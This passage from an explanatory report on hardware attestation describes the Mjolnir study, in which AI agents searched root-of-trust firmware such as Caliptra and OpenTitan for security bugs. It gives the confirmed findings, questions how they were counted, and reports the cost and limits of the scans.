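Attestation also depends on the tedious work of keeping reference values accurate, because gaps and errors in them cause false alarms. Suppose an operator has 10,000 servers with 20 reporting devices each, and one report in 1,000 fails for a harmless reason, such as a supplier forgetting to publish a hash. Every round of checks then produces 200,000 × 0.001 = 200 false alarms. Staff who spend weeks clearing them may miss a real one.

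### The Mjolnir study

Everything above depends on the root of trust working. MacDonald and colleagues tested this with Mjolnir, a system of AI agents that searches for flaws in root-of-trust code. They ran it on three parts of Caliptra, two parts of OpenTitan, and OpenPRoT, which is open-source firmware for chips that check a server's other components.

Ordinary bug-finding tools look for crashes, but a root of trust can fail without crashing, for example by carrying out a command from an unauthorised caller. Mjolnir therefore starts with a short description of what each project must protect and whom it trusts. One agent summarises the project and answers the other agents' questions. Others read the source files one at a time and report suspected flaws, and another merges duplicates. A sceptical reviewer then tries to reject each reported flaw. For each one that remains, an agent writes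 a test that triggers the flaw in the project's own test software, and the reviewer checks that the test didn't change the code to get that result. The researchers did not run any of this on real chips.

The projects' maintainers then judged the findings.

| Target | Findings judged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware (nine scans, three AI models) | 39 | 37 |
| Caliptra control-unit ROM and protocols | 10 | 9 |
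| Caliptra identity component (DPE) | 0 | 0 |
| OpenTitan ROM extension | 3 | 3 |
| OpenTitan circuit design | 5 | 5 |
| OpenPRoT services | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 68 | 64 |

The study reports 64 previously unknown security bugs, but this figure counts findings, and repeated scans of the runtime firmware often found the same bug. One model's 24 confirmed findings came from only about 16 distinct places in the code. After accounting for these repeats and for overlap between models, the 37 findings represent at most about 27 different bugs, which brings the total closer to 54 than 64. However, the maintainers judged only a sample of another model's findings, so the rest may include more real bugs.

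MacDonald and colleagues give no severity for the 64 and withhold the details until the projects have fixed the bugs. Their broad definition of a security bug includes a missing safeguard that would matter only to an attacker who could also physically tamper with the chip. When more than one maintainer judged a finding in the runtime firmware, they agreed only about half the time, mainly because one gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the bug by itself. The researchers settled the disputed cases by rechecking the code.

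Only some of the older bugs that the study used as a test have severity ratings. The researchers collected 34 flaws that Caliptra's developers had fixed since April 2026, after the training cutoff of both models tested. Five have public advisories, with one rated high severity, three medium and one low. The high-severity flaw let an attacker bypass authentication when updating the firmware of a control unit beside Caliptra. With the better model, Mjolnir found 17 of the 34 flaws, including all five with advisories. The best single agent using the same model found 12. Because Mjolnir missed half of the known flaws, a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code has no flaws.

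One of the medium-severity flaws affected the ROM and allowed a secure boot bypass. Developers can correct the ROM in the next chip, but chips already made with the faulty code will keep it. Such flaws are best found before manufacturing, and three root-of-trust projects now run Mjolnir on proposed changes. It checked more than 800 changes in four months.

Attackers can search the same public code. A scan of Caliptra's runtime firmware with the better model cost about $31, so price will not deter them. Closed firmware would slow them down somewhat, but it would also stop operators and auditors from checking a supplier's work. The maintainers' main advantage is that they see each change first, and they lose it once the chips are made.
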